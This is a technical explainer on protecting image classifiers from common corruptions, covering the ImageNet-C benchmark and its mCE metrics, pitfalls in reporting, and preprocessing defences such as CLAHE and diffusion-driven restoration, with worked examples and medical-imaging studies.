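# Protecting image classifiers from common corruptions: preprocessing, data augmentation and architecture

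## What common corruptions are and how the damage is measured

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "frog" or "space shuttle". Modern classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers. Engineers train the network on a training set, a large collection of pictures that people have labelled. After each batch of pictures, an algorithm adjusts the numbers slightly so that the network gives the correct labels more often. Engineers then run the trained network on a test set, a second labelled collection not used in training, and count the mistakes.

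The usual dataset is ImageNet, a set of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. It has 1,281,167 training images and 50,000 test images, according to *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025). Researchers usually call the test images "validation" images, although validation also means the trial runs used to tune a model. A classifier's clean error is the share of unaltered test images it gets wrong.

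Clean error measures how often a classifier is wrong on images taken in good conditions, but cameras often work in bad ones. A common corruption is a change to an image that arises without an adversary and leaves the correct label unchanged. Noise, blur, fog and heavy compression all qualify, since a blurred picture of a frog should still be labelled "frog". *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) sorts such changes by the stage of the imaging chain where they begin. Fog starts in the environment and defocus in the optics. Compression and over-smoothing come from the software that processes and encodes the picture, and other faults come from the electronics that pass it on. Origin matters because changes that look alike can behave differently, so a network that copes with one kind of blur may still fail on another. Defocus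 depends on aperture and depth, motion blur depends on movement during the exposure, and smoothing by camera software is often uniform across the frame.

### Average case, worst case and a different scene

Much of the research on robustness concerns a different threat, the adversarial perturbation: a small change to the pixels that an attacker computes in order to fool one particular classifier. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, separate the two with a pair of formulas. Let $f$ be the classifier, $D$ the distribution of ordinary images $x$ with their labels $y$, and $C$ a set of corruptions. Corruption robustness is

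$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\left[P_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\right].$$

In words: pick a corruption $c$, apply it to random images, note how often the label comes out right, and average over the corruptions. Adversarial robustness is

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p<b} P_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(x+\delta)=y\big),$$

where $\delta$ is a change to the pixel values whose size stays below a small budget $b$. The average over $C$ has become a minimum over $\delta$. Fog does not search for the pattern that will do the most harm; an attacker does. (Attackers normally compute a fresh $\delta$ for every image, which the formula glosses over.)

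The two problems are still related. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, start from a linear classifier, whose decision boundary is a flat plane. If it misclassifies a share $\mu$ of noisy copies of an image, and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ per pixel value, then the nearest misclassified image lies at distance $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ from the original, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma=0.1$ and an error rate of 1%, that distance is about 0.23. A typical noisy copy of a small colour image with 3,072 pixel values lies about 5.5 away, more than twenty times as far. The neural networks they measured were close to this linear prediction.

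Neither test can replace the other. Ford and colleagues also tested a network that had undergone adversarial training, which uses images perturbed to fool the network. On images with the most severe loss of contrast, it was right 55.3% of the time, compared with 85.7% for the ordinary network.

Common corruptions also differ from changes in the scene itself. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) reserve the term "natural" shift for test sets of unmodified photographs that differ from the training data in scene composition, object types, lighting and other unspecified ways. A corrupted image can be compared with its clean original, which shows the same object in the same pose, so any loss of accuracy is due to the corruption. Natural shifts don't allow this comparison because the photographs show different objects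 and scenes. Across 204 ImageNet models, Taori and colleagues found that robustness to synthetic changes often carried over little or not at all to natural ones.

### ImageNet-C and its rules

Hendrycks and Dietterich built the benchmark that most of this literature uses. ImageNet-C consists of the ImageNet test images with 15 corruption types applied by algorithm, in four groups:

- **Noise:** Gaussian noise, which appears in low light; shot noise, which comes from the discrete nature of light; and impulse noise, a coloured relative of salt-and-pepper speckle that bit errors can cause.
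- **Blur:** defocus, frosted glass, motion, and zoom blur, which occurs when the camera moves rapidly towards an object.
- **Weather:** snow, frost, fog and brightness, which varies with daylight.
- **Digital:** contrast, elastic transformation (small regions stretch or contract), pixelation and JPEG compression.

Each of the 15 types comes at five severities, from barely noticeable to strong enough to ruin the image. This makes 75 versions of every picture, or 3.75 million test images in all. Where possible, the corruption also varies between images at the same severity, so each image gets a different fog pattern, for example. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026) describes CIFAR-10-C as applying the same 15 types to the 10,000 small test images of CIFAR-10, a ten-class collection.

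Researchers should not train on the benchmark's 15 corruption types, and should say so if they do. They may train on ImageNet and any other data, and may use cropping, mirroring and even other distortions such as uniform noise. The rule exists because the 15 types stand in for corruptions that nobody has listed. People can cope with a photo filter they have never seen, and the benchmark is meant to measure the same ability in a network. A network trained on the 15 types can score well without that ability. For tuning, Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied four extra types, one per group: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter (rain or mud on the lens) and saturation.

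ImageNet-C is an older benchmark but is still in use. The report on the large vision model *DINOv3* (2025) includes an ImageNet-C result. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) uses the dataset alongside newer ones, and only for testing, as the benchmark's rules require.

The rule gives a working definition of an unseen corruption: a type absent from the data and augmentations used to train the classifier. Whether a corruption is unseen therefore depends on the network. Fog is unseen for a network trained on clear photographs but seen for one trained with artificial fog. Even an unseen corruption can resemble a training augmentation, so the label can overstate how new it is to the network. In 2021 Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, trained networks on pictures overlaid with shifted copies of themselves and tested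 them on motion blur. These networks had not been trained on motion blur but clearly beat one trained on clean images, presumably because a stack of shifted copies looks much like a blur.

A defence can correct the image before the classifier receives it (preprocessing), add altered pictures to the training data (data augmentation), or change the network's architecture. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) groups defences slightly differently, with a separate category for learning strategies and with image transformations at test time classed as augmentation.

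### Corruption error, mCE and relative mCE

Raw error rates on different corruptions are hard to average fairly, because fog hides an object more than a change of brightness does. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide by the errors of AlexNet, an early convolutional network from 2012 that serves purely as a yardstick. Let $E^f_{s,c}$ be the error rate of classifier $f$ on corruption $c$ at severity $s$. The corruption error is

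$$\mathrm{CE}^f_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}},$$

and the mean corruption error, mCE, is the average over the 15 types:

$$\mathrm{mCE}^f=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{c}\mathrm{CE}^f_c.$$

By convention both appear multiplied by 100, so AlexNet scores 100 and lower is better. A second measure counts only the rise above clean error:

$$\text{Relative CE}^f_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E^f_{s,c}-E^f_{\text{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}-E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\right)}.$$

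Its average over the 15 types is the relative mCE.

ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network and the standard test model in this field, has a clean error of 23.9%, compared with 43.5% for AlexNet. On Gaussian noise, averaged over the five severities, AlexNet misclassifies 88.6% of images. ResNet-50 has a corruption error of 80, which means its error rate is 80% of AlexNet's, or about 70.9%. ResNet-50's error therefore rises 47.0 points above its clean error, while AlexNet's rises 45.1 points. Dividing the first rise by the second gives ResNet-50 a relative corruption error of 104, expressed as a percentage.

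On JPEG-compressed images, AlexNet's error rate is 60.7%. ResNet-50 has a corruption error of 77, meaning its error rate is 77% of AlexNet's, or about 46.7%. Compared with clean images, the error rate rises by 22.8 points for ResNet-50 and 17.2 points for AlexNet. ResNet-50's rise is about 133% of AlexNet's when calculated from these rounded figures; the published value is 132%.

The network's corruption errors are nearly the same for noise (80) and JPEG compression (77), but it misclassifies seven in ten noisy images and fewer than half of the JPEG-compressed ones. Its performance degrades about as much as AlexNet's on noise and a third more on JPEG.

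The table does the same for all 15 corruption types. AlexNet's errors and both kinds of corruption error come from Hendrycks and Dietterich, and the ResNet-50 error rates follow by multiplication.

| Corruption | AlexNet error (%) | ResNet-50 CE | ResNet-50 error (%) | ResNet-50 relative CE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 88.6 | 80 | 70.9 | 104 |
| Shot noise | 89.4 | 82 | 73.3 | 107 |
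| Impulse noise | 92.3 | 83 | 76.6 | 107 |
| Defocus blur | 82.0 | 75 | 61.5 | 97 |
| Glass blur | 82.6 | 89 | 73.5 | 126 |
| Motion blur | 78.6 | 78 | 61.3 | 107 |
| Zoom blur | 79.8 | 80 | 63.8 | 110 |
| Snow | 86.7 | 78 | 67.6 | 101 |
| Frost | 82.7 | 75 | 62.0 | 97 |
| Fog | 81.9 | 66 | 54.1 | 79 |
| Brightness | 56.5 | 57 | 32.2 | 62 |
| Contrast | 85.3 | 71 | 60.6 | 89 |
| Elastic | 64.6 | 85 | 54.9 | 146 |
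| Pixelation | 71.8 | 77 | 55.3 | 111 |
| JPEG | 60.7 | 77 | 46.7 | 132 |

ResNet-50's worst corruption is impulse noise by raw error, glass blur by corruption error, and elastic transformation by relative corruption error. The answers differ because the last two measures divide by AlexNet's results. This division also determines how much each corruption weighs in the average. Cutting the error by one percentage point lowers the corruption error by 1.8 on brightness but only 1.1 on impulse noise. The gap is much wider in the relative measure, 7.7 against 2.0, because brightness adds only 13 points to AlexNet's error. A high relative mCE can therefore come in large part from corruptions that add little error in absolute terms.

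ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7 and a relative mCE of 105.0. It makes fewer mistakes than AlexNet on both clean and corrupted images, but corruption raises its error rate slightly more. Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude that ResNet's gains over AlexNet on corrupted images came mostly from better accuracy in general, though some other designs they tested, such as the related network ResNeXt, had a relative mCE well below 100.

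Relative mCE has a blind spot of its own. A classifier that guesses at random is wrong 99.9% of the time on clean and corrupted images alike, so it has nothing to lose and earns a relative mCE of about zero, which is a perfect score. Taori and colleagues give a less extreme case. One model falls from 80% accuracy to 75% under a shift, and another from 90% to 76%. The first degrades less; the second is still right more often. Their remedy is to ask what accuracy under the shift one would expect from a model's clean accuracy, and to count only the surplus:

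$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)).$$

Here $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is accuracy on the standard test set, $\mathrm{acc}_2$ is accuracy on the shifted one, and $\beta$ is a curve fitted to models without special robustness training. They call $\rho$ effective robustness. Because a defence could raise $\rho$ while lowering both accuracies, they require it to raise accuracy on the shifted images as well as $\rho$. Both requirements are sensible for any defence against corruptions.

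### How the measurements mislead

Average accuracy across corruptions can rise while accuracy on some of them falls. When Ford and colleagues trained the network Inception v3 with Gaussian noise added to its training images, its average accuracy on eleven other corruption types rose from 45.0% to 52.6%, but its accuracy fell from 60.0% to 54.0% on fog and from 45.2% to 39.0% on contrast. For this reason, the benchmark's own documentation, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Corruption and Perturbation Robustness (ICLR 2019)*, advises readers to check each paper for all 15 results. The average over $C$ in the definition is supposed to reflect how often each corruption occurs in the world, but the mCE weights the 15 types equally, which does not match the conditions in which any particular camera is used.

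A second source of confusion is that some papers report raw error and others report mCE. For the same ResNet-50 on the same ImageNet-C images, the raw error is about 61% (the average of the table's fourth column), while the mCE is 76.7. Mintun and colleagues report a raw error of 58.1% for their own ResNet-50 baseline, and a reader who compared that with 76.7 would see a gain of more than 18 points when there is almost none. Wang and colleagues collected results from many papers and found that a lot of them give only one of the two figures, which makes much of the literature impossible to rank.

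The baseline score for ResNet-50 also depends on which weights are used. Wang and colleagues tested a set of weights with a clean error of 19.9% and got an mCE of 67.98 and 46.4% accuracy on corrupted images, with no change to the architecture. The benchmark's documentation gives an example of a weaker baseline. It lists an augmentation called Patch Uniform at an mCE of 74.3, which is 2.4 points below the usual baseline, but the ResNet-50 in that paper started at 80.6, so the actual improvement was 6.3 points. The relevant comparison is with the same network, trained in the same way, without the defence.

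Severity levels can reasonably be compared within the same implementation of a corruption, such as fog at severity 2 and 4, but not between different corruptions, such as fog and noise at severity 3. Becker and colleagues measured how far each level moves an image from its clean original, using pixel fidelity, structural similarity and a learned measure of perceptual difference. Within the ImageNet-C family, the levels are unevenly spaced, and for some corruptions the measured distortion does not grow regularly with severity. "Gaussian blur" at severity 3 can also differ between software packages. Careful calibration only partly solves this problem. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026) adds six custom corruptions, tuned to fall within a set range of distortion at each level, but at severity 5 they were still often harsher than the standard ones.

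Papers also use different parts of the benchmark. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* reports only severity 5, while *SwordBench* (2026) omits severity 5 on the grounds that the object is often no longer visible. That objection also applies to the definition of a corruption, because saying that the correct label has survived means little if nobody could name the object. *SwordBench* and *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) both describe ImageNet-C as having 19 corruptions, counting the four validation types as well as the usual 15. An average over 19 types, or over one severity, is a different quantity from the standard score, even when it has the same name.

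The file format of the test images can greatly change the measured accuracy. Hendrycks and Dietterich distribute ImageNet-C as lightly compressed JPEG files, so every noisy picture is also slightly compressed. Their code can instead apply the corruptions in memory, which avoids this compression. Ford and colleagues tested their noise-trained Inception v3 both ways. On Gaussian noise at severity 5, it was 57% accurate in memory and 10% accurate on the published files, although a person can hardly tell the two sets of pictures apart. Averaged over the five severities, training with noise raised accuracy on Gaussian noise from 40.3% to 67.5% in memory, but only from 36.6% to 40.3% on the files.

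The benchmark's documentation strongly recommends using the files, so that everyone tests on identical images. Mintun and colleagues applied the corruptions in memory instead, and noted that the choice matters most for corruptions with fine-grained detail. Either method is valid, but a score is hard to use unless the method is reported. *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation* (2019) gives both scores, under labels that are easy to confuse. "Original mCE" is the score on the files, and "mCE" is the score without the extra compression. The drop from 57% to 10% also bears on robustness itself, because the network had learned to handle Gaussian noise and a little added compression undid most of that learning.

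The four validation types are a weak test of generality. *BIRD* (2025) trains teacher networks on all 15 standard types, transfers their robustness to student networks, and tests the students on speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation. These four are unseen by the definition above, but speckle noise resembles Gaussian and shot noise, and Gaussian blur resembles defocus blur. Mintun and colleagues point out that the validation types are perceptually similar to the test types, which makes them unsuitable for checking whether robustness generalizes to dissimilar corruptions. They suggest treating augmentations as the training set and corruptions as the test set, which makes ImageNet-C a test set of 15 items. With so few, they argue, researchers need one group of corruptions for tuning and a dissimilar group for the final test.

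## Correcting the image before it is classified

Preprocessing applies the same transformation to every image, during both training and use. Engineers like it because one good correction could serve many networks. But the correction also runs on clean images, where it can remove real detail or add false detail. Researchers have tested methods ranging from remapping brightness values, which takes a few lines of code, to redrawing the whole picture with a generative model.

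### Histogram equalisation and CLAHE

A badly lit photograph often uses only a narrow band of the available brightness values, and histogram equalisation spreads that band out. The program counts the pixels at each brightness level, adds up the counts from the darkest level to the brightest, and gives each level a new value in proportion to its running total. If the image has $n$ pixels and $L$ levels, and $h(j)$ pixels have level $j$, then level $k$ becomes

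$$T(k)=\frac{L-1}{n}\sum_{j=0}^{k}h(j),$$

rounded to the nearest whole number.

Suppose a 16-pixel image has brightness levels from 0 (black) to 7 (white), with four pixels at level 3, eight at level 4 and four at level 5. The running totals of pixels are 4, 12 and 16. Dividing these by 16 and multiplying by 7 gives 1.75, 5.25 and 7, which round to new levels of 2, 5 and 7. This widens the image's brightness range from two steps to five.

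Equalisation widens the gaps most around the levels that hold the most pixels. Level 4 holds half the pixels, so the gap between it and level 3 grows from 1 to 3.5 before rounding. This helps if the pixels differ because they show different parts of an object. But in a patch of clear sky, nearly all the pixels share two or three levels and differ mostly because of noise, which equalisation turns into visible speckle.

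Contrast limited adaptive histogram equalisation (CLAHE) works region by region and puts a cap on the stretch. Khozaimi and Nahdhiyah (2026), in *Contrast Enhancement or Noise Reduction?*, set out the steps. The program divides the image into tiles and makes a histogram for each. It cuts every count down to a clip limit $C$ and spreads the surplus evenly over all $L$ levels:

$$h'(k)=\min(h(k),C)+\frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=0}^{L-1}\max(h(j)-C,0).$$

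The program then accumulates and remaps as before, using $h'$ in place of $h$. Neighbouring tiles have different mappings, which would leave visible seams, so the program blends the mappings of adjacent tiles by bilinear interpolation, giving more weight to tiles nearer the pixel.

Suppose the 16 pixels above form one tile and the clip limit is 4. Only level 4 exceeds the limit, by four pixels. Spreading these four pixels over all eight levels adds half a pixel to each, including the empty ones.

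| Level | Pixels | Running total | New level | Pixels after clipping | Running total | New level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 1.75 → 2 | 4.5 | 6 | 2.63 → 3 |
| 4 | 8 | 12 | 5.25 → 5 | 4.5 | 10.5 | 4.59 → 5 |
| 5 | 4 | 16 | 7 | 4.5 | 15 | 6.56 → 7 |

The pixels now map to 3, 5 and 7, a gentler stretch. Before rounding, no gap between neighbouring levels exceeds 1.97, compared with 3.5 without the clip, so noise also grows less. The image-processing library OpenCV expresses the clip limit as a multiple of the average count per level. The average here is 2, so clipping at 4 corresponds to an OpenCV setting of 2.0, which recurs in the medical studies below.

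For colour images, Khozaimi and Nahdhiyah run CLAHE on the red, green and blue channels separately. They describe this as preserving the original colours, but remapping each channel independently can shift hues. The usual alternative is to convert the image to a colour space that separates lightness from colour and process only the lightness.

### What a brightness remapping can undo

Suppose a camera with better contrast had recorded the same 16 pixels at levels 1, 4 and 7 instead of 3, 4 and 5. The counts are still four, eight and four, so the running totals are the same and plain equalisation again gives 2, 5 and 7, making the flat and crisp pictures identical. The same holds for any change that keeps the brightness order of the pixels and never merges two levels, including changes nobody considered when training the classifier. CLAHE produces less noise but keeps only part of this property.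 With the clip at 4, the crisp version maps to 2, 5 and 7 and the flat one to 3, 5 and 7, so the two are much closer than before equalisation but not identical.

Loss of contrast and changes in lighting are roughly of this kind. Fog is a partial case. It lifts and compresses the brightness values by different amounts in different parts of the picture, and remapping each tile separately can correct for this to some extent. No remapping can separate two shades of grey once over-exposure has pushed both to pure white or a severe loss of contrast has rounded them to the same number.

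Remapping pixel values cannot undo blur, because blur mixes each pixel with its neighbours and remapping changes the values without unmixing them. It also cannot restore detail lost to pixelation or heavy compression. It can worsen noise, for the reason given above, and it can worsen the blocky artefacts of JPEG compression in smooth areas.

### CLAHE and denoising on ImageNet-C

Hendrycks and Dietterich tested CLAHE on their own benchmark. They took a trained ResNet-50, fine-tuned the whole network for five epochs (passes through the training data) on images processed with CLAHE, and processed the test images the same way. The mean corruption error (mCE) fell from 76.7% to 74.5%. Clean error also fell slightly, from 23.87% to 23.55%. Corruption error fell a little on nearly all corruption types, though they give no figures for each.

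This gain is small, equal to about 1.7 percentage points of raw error if spread evenly over the 15 corruption types. The experiment also lacks a control ResNet-50 fine-tuned for five more epochs on ordinary images. Wang and colleagues' tests of stronger ResNet-50 weights showed that training alone can change the score, so some of the 2.2 points may come from the additional epochs. A small improvement on nearly every type, including types that a remapping cannot repair, would fit that explanation.

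Denoising did worse, raising the mCE from 76.7% to 82.1%. Hendrycks and Dietterich used non-local means, which replaces each pixel with an average over pixels whose surroundings look similar. This averages out random noise but keeps repeated structure. They set the strength from an estimate of the noise in each image, so clean images should have changed very little. They attribute the higher error to the algorithm removing subtle details even from images without noise, which slightly blurred all the other corruption types and cancelled the gains on noisy images. Noise accounts for three of the 15 corruption types, so if those three improved at all, the other twelve got worse by more than 6.7 points on average.

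The two experiments are not a fair comparison of contrast enhancement and denoising. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe fine-tuning the network on CLAHE images but mention no fine-tuning on denoised ones. Denoising slightly smooths images, and the network might have classified them more accurately if it had been trained on such images.

### Why training and use must match

CLAHE alters images a great deal, so applying it only at test time can reduce the accuracy of a network trained without it. Lin, Yoon and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Effects of Image Degradation on Deep Neural Network Classification*. They had trained a network on X-rays without CLAHE to detect fractures of the scaphoid, a small bone in the wrist. When they applied CLAHE to 640 test images, accuracy fell from 92.0% to 88.8% at a clip limit of 1, 82.5% at 2 and 77.0% at 5.

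Nearly all of the new mistakes were missed fractures. Recall, the share of real fractures that the network found, dropped from 91% to 54%, so the network missed 136 of 295 fractures instead of 26. Precision, the share of alarms that were correct, rose slightly. The processed X-rays may well look clearer to a person. Lin and colleagues suggest that CLAHE obscured the contrast along the fracture line, and they recommend it only for networks trained on CLAHE images. They also warn hospitals that some imaging software has CLAHE built in, so a network can receive CLAHE images it wasn't trained on without anyone choosing this.

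The reverse mismatch, leaving out a correction that the network was trained with, also does harm. Boumeshed, Cherfa and colleagues (2026), in *A Modular Diabetic Retinopathy Analysis Framework for Lesion Segmentation and Severity Grading*, trained a network with CLAHE to grade diabetic eye disease, then tested it on 1,744 photographs from another collection. An earlier version of their pipeline had skipped CLAHE for this collection, so they ran the same trained network both ways. Its agreement with the reference grades, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.455 with CLAHE and 0.326 without. Of 457 patients' images that called for a referral, the network caught 160 with CLAHE and 100 without. These results show that the choice made in training has to be kept in use, but not that CLAHE is a good choice for eye photographs, because no network was trained without it.

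Another way to get a match is to fit the correction to the classifier. *Recognition-Oriented Low-Light Image Enhancement based on Global and Pixelwise Optimization* (2025) describes a two-part learned filter for dark pictures. One part adjusts overall brightness and colour balance, and the other refines the image pixel by pixel. The filter is trained so that a recognition network does better on its output, whether or not people find the result pleasing. The recognition network needs no retraining, which helps when an engineer can't change it.

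### Recent tests on medical and night-time images

Most recent trials of CLAHE come from medicine, where low contrast is common and the method is routine. Their results conflict. Khozaimi and Nahdhiyah trained three networks to sort cells from cervical smears into five classes. They trained each network separately on original images, images processed with CLAHE, and images smoothed by a Perona-Malik filter, which is designed to reduce noise while preserving edges. Test images were processed the same way as the training images. With CLAHE, ResNet-34's accuracy rose from 76.73% to 84.16%. The noise filter brought limited improvement and slightly lowered MobileNet-V2's result.

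A gain of 7.4 points is large, but it amounts to about 30 cells, because the test set was a tenth of a collection of 4,049. Each network was also trained with a single random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made in training, and changing the seed alone can shift accuracy. *Advanced cervical cancer classification* (2025), an earlier study of the same kind of images, tested more networks and had more mixed results. Most networks did better with CLAHE, but EfficientNet-B0 and EfficientNet-B1, which were among the strongest, were most accurate on the original images. The small network SqueezeNet gained more from the noise filter than from CLAHE.

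Results on eye photographs are less favourable. Paranthaman, Pichandi and Mohanty (2026), in *Fusion of ConvNeXt-Tiny and Swin-Tiny backbones*, graded diabetic eye disease with six combinations of network and training method, using three seeds for each. Their best combination was 88.34% accurate without CLAHE and 84.15% with it. Accuracy was also lower with CLAHE in four of the other combinations, and in the sixth the network failed to learn the task with or without it. However, they switched CLAHE on together with an attention module, a component that re-weights the network's features, so the losses could be due to either. The study is therefore good evidence against assuming that CLAHE helps, but only weak evidence that it does harm.

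Alajmi, Elnahal and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Multi-Dataset, Multi-Seed Evaluation of Preprocessing Strategies*, isolated the effect of preprocessing by keeping the network and training schedule fixed. They repeated every run with three seeds on three collections of eye photographs. Their task was segmentation, which means outlining a structure (here the optic disc and cup) rather than classifying the image. On one collection, the two pipelines that applied CLAHE to the whole image scored highest, and the one that also used data augmentation did better than the other. On another, all five pipelines scored within 0.0067 of each other for outlining the disc, on a scale from 0 to 1. They conclude that full-image CLAHE was the most consistently useful option, but argue for testing it on each dataset, citing earlier work in which it over-enhanced pictures that were already well exposed.

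*Optimization in Sparse 2D to Dense 3D Weakly Supervised Learning* (2026) reports a contrasting result on scans of spinal cord tissue. CLAHE lowered the overlap between predicted and true lesions in grey matter from 0.673 to 0.635, although one measure of boundary error improved.

Night photography is closer to the corruptions in ImageNet-C. *IA-CLAHE* (2026) compares several kinds of equalisation on CODaN, a set of photographs of everyday objects taken by day and by night. Its own method estimates a suitable clip limit for each image instead of using a fixed one. The figures below are percentage accuracies, apparently for day in the first column and night in the second.

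| Correction | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2 | 50.1 |
| Histogram equalisation | 77.5 | 51.6 |
| CLAHE, one tile | 77.7 | 52.2 |
| CLAHE, 8 × 8 tiles | 66.8 | 47.1 |
| Rule-based clip limit, 8 × 8 tiles | 72.9 | 54.5 |
| Estimated clip limit, one tile | 80.4 | 60.3 |
| Estimated clip limit, 8 × 8 tiles | 78.7 | 58.9 |

Standard CLAHE with 64 tiles lowered accuracy in both conditions, by 14 points in the daytime. Estimating the clip limit for each image raised accuracy by ten points at night and lowered it by less than one by day. The learned enhancers were trained only on normally lit images, not on night ones. If the classifier was trained only on unprocessed images, the mismatch described above explains some of the loss under standard CLAHE. Either way, a fixed setting that improves dark images can degrade well-lit ones. In object detection, where a network must also locate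 the objects, the same method raised the score only slightly, from 0.705 to 0.711 on dark scenes and from 0.671 to 0.686 in bad weather.

*A review of advancements in low-light image enhancement using deep learning* (2025) finds that recent learned methods for enhancing dark images have significantly improved classification, detection and segmentation. These methods target one known problem, low light, and the review's comparisons don't show how they affect images with other corruptions.

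### Redrawing the image with a diffusion model

CLAHE can exaggerate what is already in an image, but it can't add false detail. *From discarding to leveraging*, a study of eye-disease grading, prefers it to generative restoration partly for this reason. Generative methods can, in principle, repair damage that a remapping such as CLAHE can't, but they replace lost detail with plausible detail that may not match the original.

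The best-known method of this kind for common corruptions comes from Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Back to the Source*. They call it diffusion-driven adaptation, or DDA. A diffusion model is a neural network that learns to remove Gaussian noise from images in small steps. In training, an algorithm mixes a clean image $x_0$ with random noise $\epsilon$,

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,$$

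where $\bar\alpha_t$ shrinks as the step number $t$ grows, so that later versions are noisier. The network learns to predict $\epsilon$ from $x_t$. Removing a little of the predicted noise at a time then leads from a noisy image back to one that resembles the training pictures.

DDA trains such a model on uncorrupted ImageNet photographs. When a corrupted image arrives, the program adds Gaussian noise for $N$ steps, which partly hides the corruption, and then uses the model to remove noise for $N$ steps. $N$ is hard to choose because too many steps erase the object along with the corruption, while too few leave the corruption in place.

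To keep the object in place, the program steers every backward step. It takes the model's current guess at the finished picture, $\hat{x}_0$, shrinks and re-enlarges both this guess and the corrupted input $x_0$ by a factor $D$, and moves the image so as to reduce the difference:

$$x_{t-1}\leftarrow x_{t-1}-w\,\nabla_{x_t}\big\|\phi_D(x_0)-\phi_D(\hat{x}_0)\big\|_2.$$

Here $\phi_D$ shrinks and re-enlarges the image, which discards fine detail, and $w$ sets the strength. The coarse layout therefore comes from the input, while the model can redraw the rest. Finally, the unchanged classifier labels both the corrupted image and the redrawn one, and the program averages the two sets of class probabilities.

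Gao and colleagues tested DDA on ImageNet-C at severity 5 only. DDA raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 18.7% to 29.7%. They also tested smaller (T) and larger (B) versions of two newer network families, Swin and ConvNeXt, and measured accuracy on the redrawn image without the averaging step.

| Classifier | Corrupted image (%) | Redrawn image (%) | Average of both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 18.7 | 28.4 | 29.7 |
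| Swin-T | 33.1 | 34.6 | 40.0 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 39.3 | 39.3 | 44.2 |
| Swin-B | 40.5 | 38.6 | 44.5 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 45.6 | 42.8 | 49.4 |

For ResNet-50, redrawing accounts for almost all of the improvement. For the stronger networks, redrawing alone makes no difference or does harm on average, and the improvement of four to five points appears only when the predictions for the original and redrawn pictures are averaged. That makes sense if redrawing helps greatly with some corruptions but ruins pictures with others. A classifier is often less confident about a ruined picture, so the prediction for the other picture tends to dominate the average.

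The results by corruption type fit this account. DDA works well on fine-grained damage such as Gaussian noise, impulse noise and JPEG artefacts. It fails on fog, frost and changes of brightness, and without the averaging step accuracy on some of these would drop sharply. Gao and colleagues suggest that the diffusion model treats such images as natural ones. ImageNet contains pale and misty photographs, so nothing in the model's training would lead it to remove the mist. CLAHE is most likely to help with contrast and lighting, and cannot be expected to help with noise.

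No single value of $D$ suits every type of corruption. With $D=2$, which ties the redrawn image closely to the input, ResNet-50 was 50.4% accurate on shot noise and 9.5% on glass blur, before averaging. With $D=8$, which gives the model much more freedom, the figures were 40.4% and 19.7%. A noisy input has more fine detail worth keeping than a blurred one. Engineers don't know in advance which corruption will occur, so they can't choose $D$ to match it. Gao and colleagues used $D=4$ throughout.

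The diffusion model trains only on ordinary photographs, so every ImageNet-C corruption is nominally unseen. But it is trained to remove Gaussian noise, and the gains are largest on similar corruptions. Gao and colleagues therefore also tested on ImageNet-C-bar, a set of ten further corruption types that Mintun and colleagues chose to look unlike the original ones. ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 25.8% to 29.4%, but the benefit disappeared for the modern networks, with Swin-T falling from 44.2% to 43.8% and ConvNeXt-T from 47.2% to 46.3%. The result was more encouraging on a test set of pictures with added watermarks, where DDA raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 47.4% to 58.3%.

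Harm to clean images is harder to judge. When Gao and colleagues ran undamaged photographs through the procedure, the results looked almost the same as the originals, but the model added detail to a picture of a peacock that was not in the original. Their main results table gives clean accuracy only for classifiers used without correction. Such a change would hardly matter in a photo album, but inventing or erasing a lesion in a medical scan could matter a great deal, and overall accuracy might not reveal it.

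### Computing time

Diffusion is slow because the model has to run once for every step. On a GeForce RTX 2080 Ti, a 2018 graphics card, DDA took 13.5 seconds per image. At that rate, processing one corrupted copy of the 50,000 ImageNet test images would take nearly eight days. A faster sampling method cut the time to 2.4 seconds per image but lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 29.7% to 27.0%. Equalisation only counts and looks up pixel values, so it takes negligible time by comparison.

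Later work has focused on reducing the number of diffusion steps. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes a successor to DDA called Decorruptor-CM, which comes from *Efficient Diffusion-Driven Corruption Editor for Test-Time Adaptation* (2024). It runs diffusion on a compressed representation of the image instead of on the pixels, and a second round of training, called consistency distillation, teaches a model to replace many small steps with a few large ones. The survey also lists corrections that don't use diffusion. Some use the Fourier transform to split an image into amplitude (the strength of its coarse and fine patterns) and phase (their position), then replace the image's amplitudes with ones taken from the training data.

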